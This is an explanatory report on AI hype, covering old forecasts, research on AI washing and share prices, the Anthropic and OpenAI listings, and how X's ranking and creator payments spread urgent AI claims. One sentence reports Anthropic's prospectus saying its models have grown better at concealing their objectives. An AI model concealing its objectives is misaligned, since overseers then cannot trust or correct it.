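People repeat these cases because the speakers were famous and the mistakes were large, so they are not a random sample. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Scientists who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. Few people quote Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who said in the early 1960s that machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future".

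Some of the best-known failed predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also described a robot called Shakey hurrying from office to office, when it could barely manage a straight corridor, and gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was too optimistic, but less so than the popular quotation suggests.

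Promises that came true attract less attention than those that failed. Haigh notes that computer scientists also made overoptimistic predictions about graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that the technology eventually surpassed them. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of all the promises people made in a given year, including the dull ones, and no such list exists for most of AI's history.

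Pessimists have made large mistakes too. Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, saying that none had succeeded. In 1997, after Kasparov's defeat, an astrophysicist told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players nineteen years later. Haigh, who is otherwise harshly critical of AI, says that machine learning exceeded expectations in one application after another in the 2010s.

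These cases are therefore better evidence about predicted dates than about whether a technology will work. Most of what Rosenblatt, Dostert, Simon and Brin promised did arrive, often through a method nobody had in mind at the time. Conversable Economist sensibly concluded in 2020 that old overoptimism does not show that new optimism is unfounded, but that the people who know a field best may be too excited to see how hard its problems are.

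In the table, each delay runs from the promised date to the first result that fits the promise reasonably well, or to December 2026 if there has been none. Several of the delays depend on how generously one reads the promise.

| Promise | Speaker | Who was paying | Deadline | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in important fields (1954) | Leon Dostert | Georgetown and IBM, later the CIA and other agencies | 1957–59 | Rough translations in use by the mid-1960s; free web service in 1997 | About 5 to 40 years |
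| World chess champion (1957) | Simon and Newell | Carnegie; RAND | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | 30 years |
| Important new theorem (1957) | Simon and Newell | Carnegie; RAND | 1967 | Robbins conjecture in 1996; Erdős's conjecture in 2026 | 29 or 59 years |
| Reading handwriting, obeying speech, perhaps translating (1958) | Frank Rosenblatt | US Navy | None | Neural networks did these things between the 1990s and the 2010s | No deadline; 35 to 60 years after the claim |
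| Any work a man can do (1960) | Herbert Simon | Carnegie | 1980 | Not yet | 46 years so far |
| Computers that converse in ordinary language (1981) | Fifth Generation project | Japanese government | About 1991 | Project closed in 1992; ChatGPT appeared in 2022 | About 30 years |
| Self-driving military vehicle (1983) | DARPA | US government | About 1993 | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987; driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020 | About 27 years, for a civilian version |
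| Self-driving cars for ordinary people (2012) | Sergey Brin | Google | 2017 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 | 3 years |
| Watson to help end cancer (2013) | IBM and MD Anderson | MD Anderson and IBM | None | MD Anderson shelved the project; IBM sold the business in 2022 | Abandoned |
| Complete autonomy for Tesla cars (2015) | Elon Musk | Tesla's investors and customers | End of 2017 | Some rides without staff in one city in January 2026 | At least 8 years |
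| Deep learning better than radiologists (2016) | Geoffrey Hinton | Google and the University of Toronto | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Good at some tasks; hospitals train more radiologists than before | Not yet true of the whole job |

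## Whether investors reward urgent talk about AI

Musk's deadlines gave Tesla's customers a reason to pay early. Shareholders can reward a promise about AI even faster, by bidding up a company's shares the same day. Researchers have measured this reward at ordinary companies, where staff records show whether the companies acted on what they said. They know much less about the frontier labs, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares before November 2026.

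### Talk and hiring at 721 American companies

AI washing means overstating a company's use of AI or investment in it. Li (2025) looked for it in *AI Washing* by comparing what managers of American public companies said about AI with those companies' workforces.

Li measured "talk" using earnings calls, where managers present quarterly results to investors. Li used only the prepared remarks, since managers choose those words in advance. For each year, a language program found the 100 terms that managers used most similarly to "AI", so the list could include "generative AI" when it appeared in 2023. ChatGPT then read the passages containing these terms and kept those about current, in-house AI work that needed skilled staff. A company's talk score is the frequency of the terms in its remarks, with more weight on terms closer in use to "AI".

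"Walk" is the share of a company's positions that employees describe in their résumés using at least one of that year's AI terms. The average was 0.39%.

The sample covers 721 companies from 2016 to mid-2024, all of which mentioned AI on at least one call. Li left out the technology sector to study companies that might use AI rather than sell it.

Companies that talked more about AI employed more AI staff, but mainly because large, well-funded companies did more of both. When Li compared each company with its own past, more talk did not lead to more AI staff over the next two years, although it had before 2019. Companies with more AI staff later filed more AI patents, while those that talked more filed slightly fewer.

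Résumés are an imperfect record of investment. A company that trained its existing staff to use AI would appear to have done nothing if those employees never updated their job descriptions, and employees can exaggerate. But these errors would need to have worsened after 2019 to explain why companies' talk about AI stopped predicting their hiring.

### What happened to share prices

Li next compared each company's share price with the market over the three days around an earnings call. An increase of one standard deviation in AI talk was associated with a gain of about a quarter of a percent, or $5 million for a company worth $2 billion. That is a large increase in talk, since most calls contained none that passed the filter. Having more AI staff brought no immediate gain.

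The longer-term results differ between two versions of the study. In a poster version of *AI Washing*, presented in January 2026, Li reported a smaller reward for hiring and a clearer penalty for talk than in the other version. The figures below are for one standard deviation of each measure.

| | Li's 2025 paper | Li's 2026 poster |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, over three days | +0.25% | +0.2% |
| Talk, after about a year | +1.4%, or −1.2% if the company had no AI staff in the following year | −1.9% |
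| AI staff, after about a year | +25% | +9.3% |

Both versions support a small short-term gain. The paper labels the talk as coming from the previous quarter's call, so investors may not have been reacting to what they had just heard. The later fall is less certain, because in the paper it applies only to companies that did not follow up. The reward for hiring is too large to be the effect of hiring alone. One standard deviation is about twelve extra AI positions per thousand, and it is hard to believe that these alone made a company worth a quarter more. Companies that were already about to do well probably hired more AI staff.

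To examine motive, Li ranked chief executives by how much their personal wealth rose when the share price rose by 1%. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives were in the top fifth increased their AI talk by almost one standard deviation more than those in the bottom fifth, but the two groups barely differed in hiring. They had followed similar trends before the release.

According to the poster, companies also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week before they sold new shares, again without hiring more AI staff. Investors rewarded AI talk about seven times as much on those calls. If that means seven times the usual 0.2%, a company selling $200 million of shares would raise almost $3 million more. This finding is the closest match to the charge that people hype AI to raise money, but the poster does not give the number of share sales behind it, and a few unusual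 sales could produce a ratio of seven.

Professional investors were less swayed by talk about AI. Funds that specialise in AI companies were more likely to hold companies with AI staff. They were also slightly more likely to hold companies that talked about AI, but not if those companies then had no AI staff for a year.

### China and the S&P 500

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, ran a similar test on about 2,300 Chinese companies from 2018 to mid-2025. They counted AI terms in company reports and presentations, and had an AI model judge whether the charts beside the text contained technical detail or only decorative pictures. Companies with vague pictures scored higher for exaggeration. As in the United States, rhetoric did not predict later investment. Wen and Guo report that companies with exaggerated claims beat the market for three to six months and lagged behind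 it over the following six.

Their measure of investment is weaker than Li's because it combines patent quality, spending on intangible assets and the pay of research staff, much of which may have nothing to do with AI. They also classed 12.4% of their observations as AI washing, meaning that rhetoric was in the top 30% for the industry and later investment was in the bottom half. About 15% of observations would fall in that group if rhetoric and investment were unrelated, so the figure is weak evidence of how common deception is.

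*Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper, also found that companies were overvalued for about three quarters after AI washing. All three studies found an early gain, but their findings differ on how long it lasts.

Mentioning AI no longer sets a company apart. John Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet, counted the term on 331 of 485 earnings calls by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between mid-December 2025 and early March 2026. In *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited “AI”* (Butters, 2026), he reported that shares in the companies that mentioned AI had risen by an average of 1.5% since the end of December, compared with 5.6% for the rest.

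Three months later the order had reversed. Butters (2026) reported in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* that companies that mentioned AI had gained an average of 13.1% since December, compared with 7.7% for the others. The median gain for companies that mentioned AI was still slightly lower, at 5.5% against 6.2%, so a few very large winners had pulled up the average. FactSet had found an earlier reversal too, with companies that mentioned AI behind in the summer of 2024 and ahead in late 2025.

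These comparisons are nearly useless as a test of whether investors reward talk about AI. Almost every technology company mentions AI, so the comparisons mostly show whether technology shares are outperforming the rest of the market. They don't contradict Li, who excluded technology companies and compared each remaining company with itself over time.

### New names

During the internet boom, investors rewarded some companies just for changing their names. The finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed to internet-style names, usually ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares beat the market by about 74%. Companies with little internet business gained as much as those with a lot.

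The study found no later reversal, but its data ended before the crash of 2000. Cooper, Rau and others then studied companies that removed ".com" from their names after the crash and found a gain of about 64% over sixty days. Investors had rewarded companies for adding ".com" during the boom and for removing it after the crash, although neither change altered what the companies sold.

Allbirds, an American shoe company, tried something similar in April 2026. After agreeing to sell its shoe business, it announced that it would become a supplier of AI computing called NewBird AI, with $50 million in new financing. Its shares rose by more than 500% in a day. Allbirds was planning to change its business as well as its name, and the case is well known because the jump was so large. It shows that a label can still move a very small company's share price, but not that it usually does. Li's figure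 of a quarter of a percent is a better guide to the effect on a typical company in a normal quarter.

### What companies may legally say

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first AI washing cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had claimed to use clients' data in an AI system that picked investments, but had no such system. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

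Later cases involved more money. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had completed them by hand. Shareholders have also sued companies. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks such suits, counted fifteen class actions about AI in 2024, up from seven the year before. In 2025 investors sued Apple over its statements about how soon it would deliver a more capable version of Siri.

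A company can be punished for a false statement of fact, but American courts usually dismiss claims over "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A manager's statement that the company is leading an AI revolution almost certainly can't be proved wrong, unlike a statement that its software takes 90% of orders without human help. In 2023, a federal court in Ohio let investors sue Upstart, a company that uses AI to judge borrowers, over specific statements about how well its model adapted to a changing economy, but not over some of the vaguer praise.

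Predictions get extra legal protection. Under a 1995 US law, a listed company is generally not liable for a forecast that turns out wrong if it gave meaningful warnings alongside it. The Supreme Court has also held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it is mistaken. A chief executive who sincerely expects AGI within two years therefore takes little legal risk by saying so, but would take a large one by inventing a customer. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep its boldest claims vague and hard to check.

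### From ordinary companies to the labs

Li's results support part of the case against the labs. If managers talk more about AI when they are paid in shares or about to sell some, people who run labs may do the same, and labs have been raising money almost continuously.

But Li was checking companies' claims about their own activities. A manufacturer that says it is building AI but hires nobody to do so has misled its shareholders. Even a hundred such cases would not be evidence about how fast AI is improving, or against a forecast of AGI by 2030. Labs would also pass Li's test easily, because they employ thousands of AI specialists and spend far more on AI than any company in the sample. Outsiders doubt whether the labs' research will lead where their leaders say, and counting résumés cannot settle that question.

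Until recently, nobody could measure how the stock market reacted to the labs' claims. Private investors agree on a valuation with a lab every few months, after seeing private information. If the valuation rises between two funding rounds, the increase might reflect new revenue, a better model or a persuasive speech.

### The stock market listings

Anthropic was the first of the two to list. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion Musk's SpaceX raised in June. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic began trading on 19 November despite investors' fears of an AI bubble. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, when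 American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

The 17% gain is weak evidence of a frenzy. American companies have gained just under 20% on average on their first day of trading since 1980, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter. These gains occur because banks tend to underprice new shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation shows that investors expect enormous profits, but they could expect those without believing in superintelligence.

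A prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares, is a better source on the labs' claims than a podcast because buyers can sue if the prospectus contains a serious error or omission. The legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. Anthropic says in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

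Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they play the danger down "quite a lot" and that Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Nolan was comparing the filing with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people have said. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which is much more specific than the filing's "could".

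Lawyers include every danger they can think of in a company's list of risks, because a company is harder to sue over something it has warned about. The passage on extinction is therefore weak evidence either that Anthropic considers extinction likely or that it is using the danger as advertising.

Anthropic's spending is stronger evidence of what its leaders believe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion and the money it has in hand at $131 billion. Commitments that large, which count as "walk" in Li's terms, suggest that the leaders believe their forecasts. They also give the leaders a strong reason to keep others believing those forecasts, since future customers and investors will have to provide most of the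 money.

Shareholders will have limited power to change Anthropic's course. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. This protects the founders from being voted out if the share price falls, but Anthropic could still need to raise more money.

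OpenAI is still private. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, after Anthropic had done the same. Investors therefore have no public OpenAI prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described reports that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. The news hurt shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors.

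In September Altman said of going public, "I would say not 2026," and this time he attributed the wait to the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both explanations may be true, but only the second makes the company look responsible, so outsiders learn little from hearing him say it.

### Softer talk about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. A year later he and Altman both sounded more hopeful. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Altman told a conference in late May 2026 that he had been roughly right about the technology and badly wrong about its social and economic effects. Amodei wrote in June that he had wanted to give governments and companies time to adapt, not to be a prophet of doom. He still thought lasting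 job losses were possible.

Altman's admission came less than two weeks before OpenAI filed for its listing, but the listing may not have caused the change. The Italian newspaper article *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (Il Post, 2026) argues that chief executives have realised that apocalyptic forecasts no longer help business. *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, names the planned listings as one of several pressures, along with public hostility to AI and the fact that employment has not collapsed.

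Executives at companies that had been listed for over a decade changed their tone too. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, said in 2025 that AI would shrink the company's workforce, but by February 2026 he was talking about the jobs AI could create. Shortly after Meta began laying off 8,000 people, Mark Zuckerberg said there should in theory be more jobs in future. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. The listings may have affected what Altman and Amodei said, but they can't explain a change this broad.

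The economist David Autor offered two explanations for the softer tone that fit the wider group of executives. They may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected, and they may have realised that saying a wonderful new product will wreck the economy is bad business. Because either could explain the softer tone, it is poor evidence about jobs.

### The fall in software shares in February 2026

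Urgent claims about AI can also lower share prices. In early February 2026, investors sold shares in companies whose products they thought AI might replace. The sharpest falls came on 3 February, a few days after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude system handle legal and other office work. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16% in a day.

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, which sells investment research by subscription, added to the anxiety with an essay written as if it were a report from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment exceeds 10% and share prices have fallen by more than a third. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. The essay spread quickly on social media. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by about 1%, and American Express and DoorDash, both named in the essay, each fell by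 more than 6%.

The essay was published after software shares fell at the start of the month, so it cannot have caused that fall. Investors had other bad news that Monday too. President Trump had announced higher tariffs over the weekend, and Anthropic had described how Claude could modernise the old code that brings IBM a lot of business. IBM's shares fell by about 13%. The essay probably had its clearest effect on the companies it discussed, whose shares fell much further than the market although it contained no new facts about them.

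Nvidia's shares fell by 5.46% on 26 February, the day after the company announced record results. Investors who simply believed that AI was about to replace office workers should have wanted those shares, because Nvidia's chips would run the AI. Fortune (2026) quoted a research firm's name for the mood, "AI derangement syndrome", and noted that American shares were lagging far behind those of Britain, Japan and South Korea. Investors seemed to fear both that AI would work too well for software companies to survive and that it would not work well enough to justify the industry's spending on chips.

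The sell-off also helps explain why companies that mentioned AI trailed the others in FactSet's March figures. Nearly all software companies mention AI, and they had just had a terrible month. Between the end of March and June, companies that mentioned AI gained 12.7% on average, against 2.6% for the others. Share prices changed direction within weeks, but the essay's forecast of mass unemployment cannot be checked until 2028.

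## How social feeds, paid posters and newsrooms select urgent claims

Citrini's essay was one of many AI forecasts posted in February 2026, and most of the others reached almost nobody. Which forecasts spread depends partly on how software orders social feeds, who pays for posts, and what editors choose to print.

### How a feed ranks posts

Large social platforms mostly use engagement ranking, which means ordering posts by how likely each user is to react to them. X, which was called Twitter until July 2023, has published parts of its method. Its "For You" feed works roughly like this:

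1. The software collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that this user will like each post, repost it, reply to it, look at it for at least two minutes, and so on. In April 2023 Twitter used ten such predictions.
3. The software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed. Whatever the user does next becomes new training data.

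Twitter's feed algorithm has given replies much more weight than likes. In the company's 2023 documentation, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply that the original poster answered counted for 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the weight of a predicted reply at up to 27 times that of a predicted like. CSMaP's figure for replies is twice as high.

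Suppose one post reports that an AI system passed a test, with caveats, and another announces that half of all office jobs will vanish within two years. A user has a 4% chance of liking the first, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. For the second, the chances are 2%, 1% and 1.5%. If the feed weights a like at 0.5, a repost at 1 and a reply at 13.5, the first post scores 0.057 and the second 0.22. The second scores about four times as high because users are more likely to argue with it, even though they are half as likely to like it.

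A sceptic who replies that a forecast is nonsense therefore helps it spread. This sum doesn't measure whether a post is true or what its author stands to gain, so Jacob Coxon's resignation thread and a salesman's boast would rank equally if users were equally likely to react to them.

The exact weights may have changed, because X released new code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and updated it in May. According to X's documentation (2026), a model based on Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, now ranks the posts.

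### What ranking promotes

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. The 806 American participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

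Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets ordinarily differ from one another). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets also expressed more anxiety, by 0.23, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more than the latest ones, and they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the latest political ones. But Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking makes people spend longer on the site, which gives the company a reason to keep ranking tweets.

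The same people received both sets of tweets, so users' choice to follow angry accounts can't alone explain the result. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and Milli and colleagues looked only at the top of the feed during two weeks in 2023. Ranking promoted anxiety, the emotion closest to an urgent warning about AI, only half as strongly as anger.

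Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to express values the users shared (average correlation 0.30), but posts the ranking promoted tended to express values they did not share (correlation −0.15). The researchers suspect that replies are the reason, since people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded reactions, but X weights them heavily. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally.

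Headlines offer a cleaner test, because a website can randomly show different people different headlines for the same story. Upworthy, an American site that became famous for clickbait in the 2010s, ran many such experiments. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) filtered 22,743 of them down to 12,448, which covered 53,699 headlines seen 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

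These effects are small. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so a negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or roughly 320 extra clicks for every million people. That increase is useful to a site that publishes all day, but it would not make a dull story very popular. Robertson and colleagues also found that words of sadness raised clicks, while words of fear slightly lowered them.

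Other research suggests that low-quality news sources also do well. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. When a user shared links to both low-quality and high-quality news sites, the low-quality links consistently drew more engagement. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that readers are more likely to post links to negative articles, which gives those articles an advantage before any feed ranks them.

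### Evidence from posts about AI

None of these studies tested claims about AI. Of the studies that looked at posts about AI, the closest is *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), which sorted discussions of generative AI in Reddit's education forums into themes and compared how many comments each theme drew. Most themes were negative in tone, and the more negative ones generally drew more comments. Posts about AI taking people's jobs were an exception, since they were among the negative ones but drew an average of 8 comments each, compared with 16 for all posts.

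This is only weak evidence against the idea that any frightening claim about AI will spread. Teachers and students are an unusual audience, and comments are only one kind of engagement. The researchers treat a high number of comments as a sign of disagreement, so readers may have commented less on the posts about jobs because they accepted them.

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compared posts that people wrote with the help of AI to other posts by the same people. It studied AI-assisted writing rather than claims about AI, but it found that more positive posts drew more engagement, the opposite of the Upworthy result. Longer posts and posts that explicitly asked readers to respond also drew more engagement.

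On this evidence, ranking favours posts that people argue about, and favours anger more than fear. This is a narrower conclusion than the common complaint that social media rewards doom. An urgent claim about AI reaches more people if it starts an argument, which a confident prediction of a date or a threat to somebody's profession is likely to do. This can mislead people who judge expert opinion from a feed, because the most disputed forecasts are often the most extreme.

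### What X pays for

X has shared revenue with its users since the summer of 2023. Its formula is secret, but Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception, sums it up as more money for more engagement. In early 2026, according to X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026), the company more than doubled the fund for these payments and began basing them on how often paying subscribers saw a post in their home feeds. It also offered $1 million in a contest for long articles. Under these rules, a writer's income depended on where the ranking software placed their posts.

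Nikita Bier, X's head of product, spent much of 2026 trying to fix the scheme. In March Musk stopped him from giving more weight to views from a user's own region, which would have made it harder for people abroad to earn money by stirring up American politics. In April Bier reduced payments to "aggregator" accounts, which mostly repost other people's material, to 60%, and planned a further 20% cut. EMARKETER's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators* quotes his complaint that clickbait was "flooding the timeline".

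Around the start of July, Bier, an X executive, published internal data that, according to Indicator, confirmed that X's highest-paid creators were bad for the platform. Indicator had long argued that the payments rewarded "rage-baiters, content thieves, and misinformation merchants". Bier's admission that his company had been paying the wrong people is more believable than praise for the scheme would have been, though he was also making the case for his own redesign.

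X announced that redesign in August. Moon (2026) reported in *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program* that the old payments would stop after 7 September. Arise TV's *X to end revenue sharing, launches new rewards scheme for creators* quotes the company's promise to reward people for "sharing original content and contributing meaningfully". To qualify, a user needs 500 verified followers and 500,000 views from verified users within 90 days, according to Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026). Reporting, analysis and commentary all count as original.

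The new rules should reduce the income of people who copy posts. They will probably do less to curb exaggeration, because an alarming forecast that a user invents counts as original, and users still need a large audience to qualify for payment.

Some people post about AI hoping to be paid by someone other than X. Bier said X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write automatic replies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes him as saying that "the bulk of them were spamming thought-leadership slop about artificial intelligence". Their owners wanted to build an audience and then accept offers from AI companies to promote products. He described them as "just plain old grifters" with no political aims.

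Bier gave no breakdown of the 42,000, so "the bulk" could mean 55% or 95%, and outsiders cannot check how X worked out what the owners wanted. Still, his description shows how someone with no view about AI can profit from sounding excited about it. Tens of thousands of automatic replies can also make a subject look more popular than it is. Under the 2023 weights, the replies would also have raised the ranking of the posts they answered, unless X's software recognised them as fake.

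### Paid promotion

CNBC reported in February 2026 that Google and Microsoft have paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months (findings summarised in Shibu, 2026, *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*). Other AI companies pay up to $100,000 for a single post. Generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on American digital advertising in 2025, over twice as much as the year before.

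Most of these deals are for demonstrations. A creator might use an AI assistant to find a mistake in a program or speed up research. These videos can flatter the product, since the creator may film only the attempt that worked, but viewers can try the same task themselves. The videos don't have to include any claim about when AI will change the world. Some creators refuse the money. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote image generators because he thinks AI will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

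Covert campaigns about AI policy are harder for readers to recognise. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell's November 2026 investigation for Model Republic, found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles about AI on X over more than a year. Dowdell used the links in the posts to trace the campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company. Many links passed through a tracking address that recorded which influencer had sent each reader, and some of the final addresses named Urban Legend as the source. In an archived copy of its contract terms, the company promised creators a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up.

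Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, each promoting a different article. The most common attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", or defended the Trump administration's position on China and chips, including sales by Nvidia. Most of the rest argued against regulation or otherwise supported the industry, and some attacked "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. If these campaigns are typical, people who pay for opinions about AI policy more often want the public to worry less about AI than to worry more.

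The evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns is strong, but it is much less clear who paid for them. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns had links to a group associated with David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump. Most of the posts had no disclosure, and Urban Legend declined to comment. It works for many clients with conflicting aims, which may be why some of its influencers attacked OpenAI while another advertised for a group connected to OpenAI's president.

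Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies, so it has an interest in exposing its opponents. Model Republic has published the underlying data, though, so readers can follow the links themselves. The investigation also covers only one marketing company, which mainly works with right-wing influencers. A group paying for posts that raise alarm about AI might use a different company.

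### Matt Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening"

The most widely seen urgent claim of early 2026 was an essay of about 5,000 words that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted on X around 10 February. Fortune printed a shorter version the next day. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compares the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet taken Covid seriously. Shumer writes that he no longer does the technical work in his job. He describes an app to an AI system, leaves it alone for four hours and returns to find it has written the code, tested the buttons and made its own revisions. He says the result is "usually perfect".

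He says lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers will go through what he has experienced in one to five years, and that "nothing that can be done on a computer is safe in the medium ...". He repeats Amodei's forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. He also thinks AI might be capable of "massive disruption" by the end of 2026, though the effects would take longer to spread.

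Shumer's original essay contained more evidence. A passage reproduced in *something big is happening* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its model GPT-5.3 Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", because the team had used early versions to find errors in its training. Shumer also cited METR, a research organisation that measures AI by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks it can complete. That time was doubling every four to seven months, according to Velikov's summary in *Something Big Is Happening*.

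Shumer had several reasons to want attention. He runs OthersideAI, which sells a writing assistant called HyperWrite, and invests in other AI companies. He disclosed in the essay that he had spent six years building an AI start-up and investing in the field. He told readers to follow him on X for advice about new models and to share the essay, because "most people won't hear it until it's too late". X's payments for views may have been another reason.

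Shumer's critics overstated one of these interests. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, who mocked Shumer, a seller of AI tools, for telling people to "pay for AI tools like his". Shumer recommended paying $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, which compete with his own product, HyperWrite, so the essay promoted him more than it promoted HyperWrite.

The essay drew more than 20 million views in its first 24 hours and 65 million after two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* puts the eventual total at over 80 million. X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so the number of people who read the whole essay will be much lower. When Mediaite counted 33 million views, the post had 53,000 likes, or about one for every 620 views.

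The essay's form probably helped. It was long and asked readers to share it, and both features were associated with higher engagement in the research on AI-assisted writing. It also told members of a dozen professions that a machine would soon do their work, which invited replies. Mediaite reports that journalists at the same conservative outlet took opposite sides, and that a software engineer accused Shumer of "lying for engagement". Each argument would have made the essay more visible.

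### The criticisms and the Reflection affair

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical about language models, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". His main complaint, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, is that Shumer gave no data for his claim that AI writes complex apps without errors. Marcus also points out that the essay's description of METR's measure omits that a model "completes" tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, and that the tasks are mostly in software. An assistant that fails half the time is useful, but not reliable enough to prepare a client's tax return unsupervised.

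Marcus also says that Shumer ignored another METR study, in which programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The study matters here because much of Shumer's essay rests on his impression of his own work. But Marcus concedes that something had changed in recent months. He quotes a skilled programmer who could now "sometimes" give an AI system a description and get back the right answer, which is closer to Shumer's "usually" than the tone of the dispute suggests.

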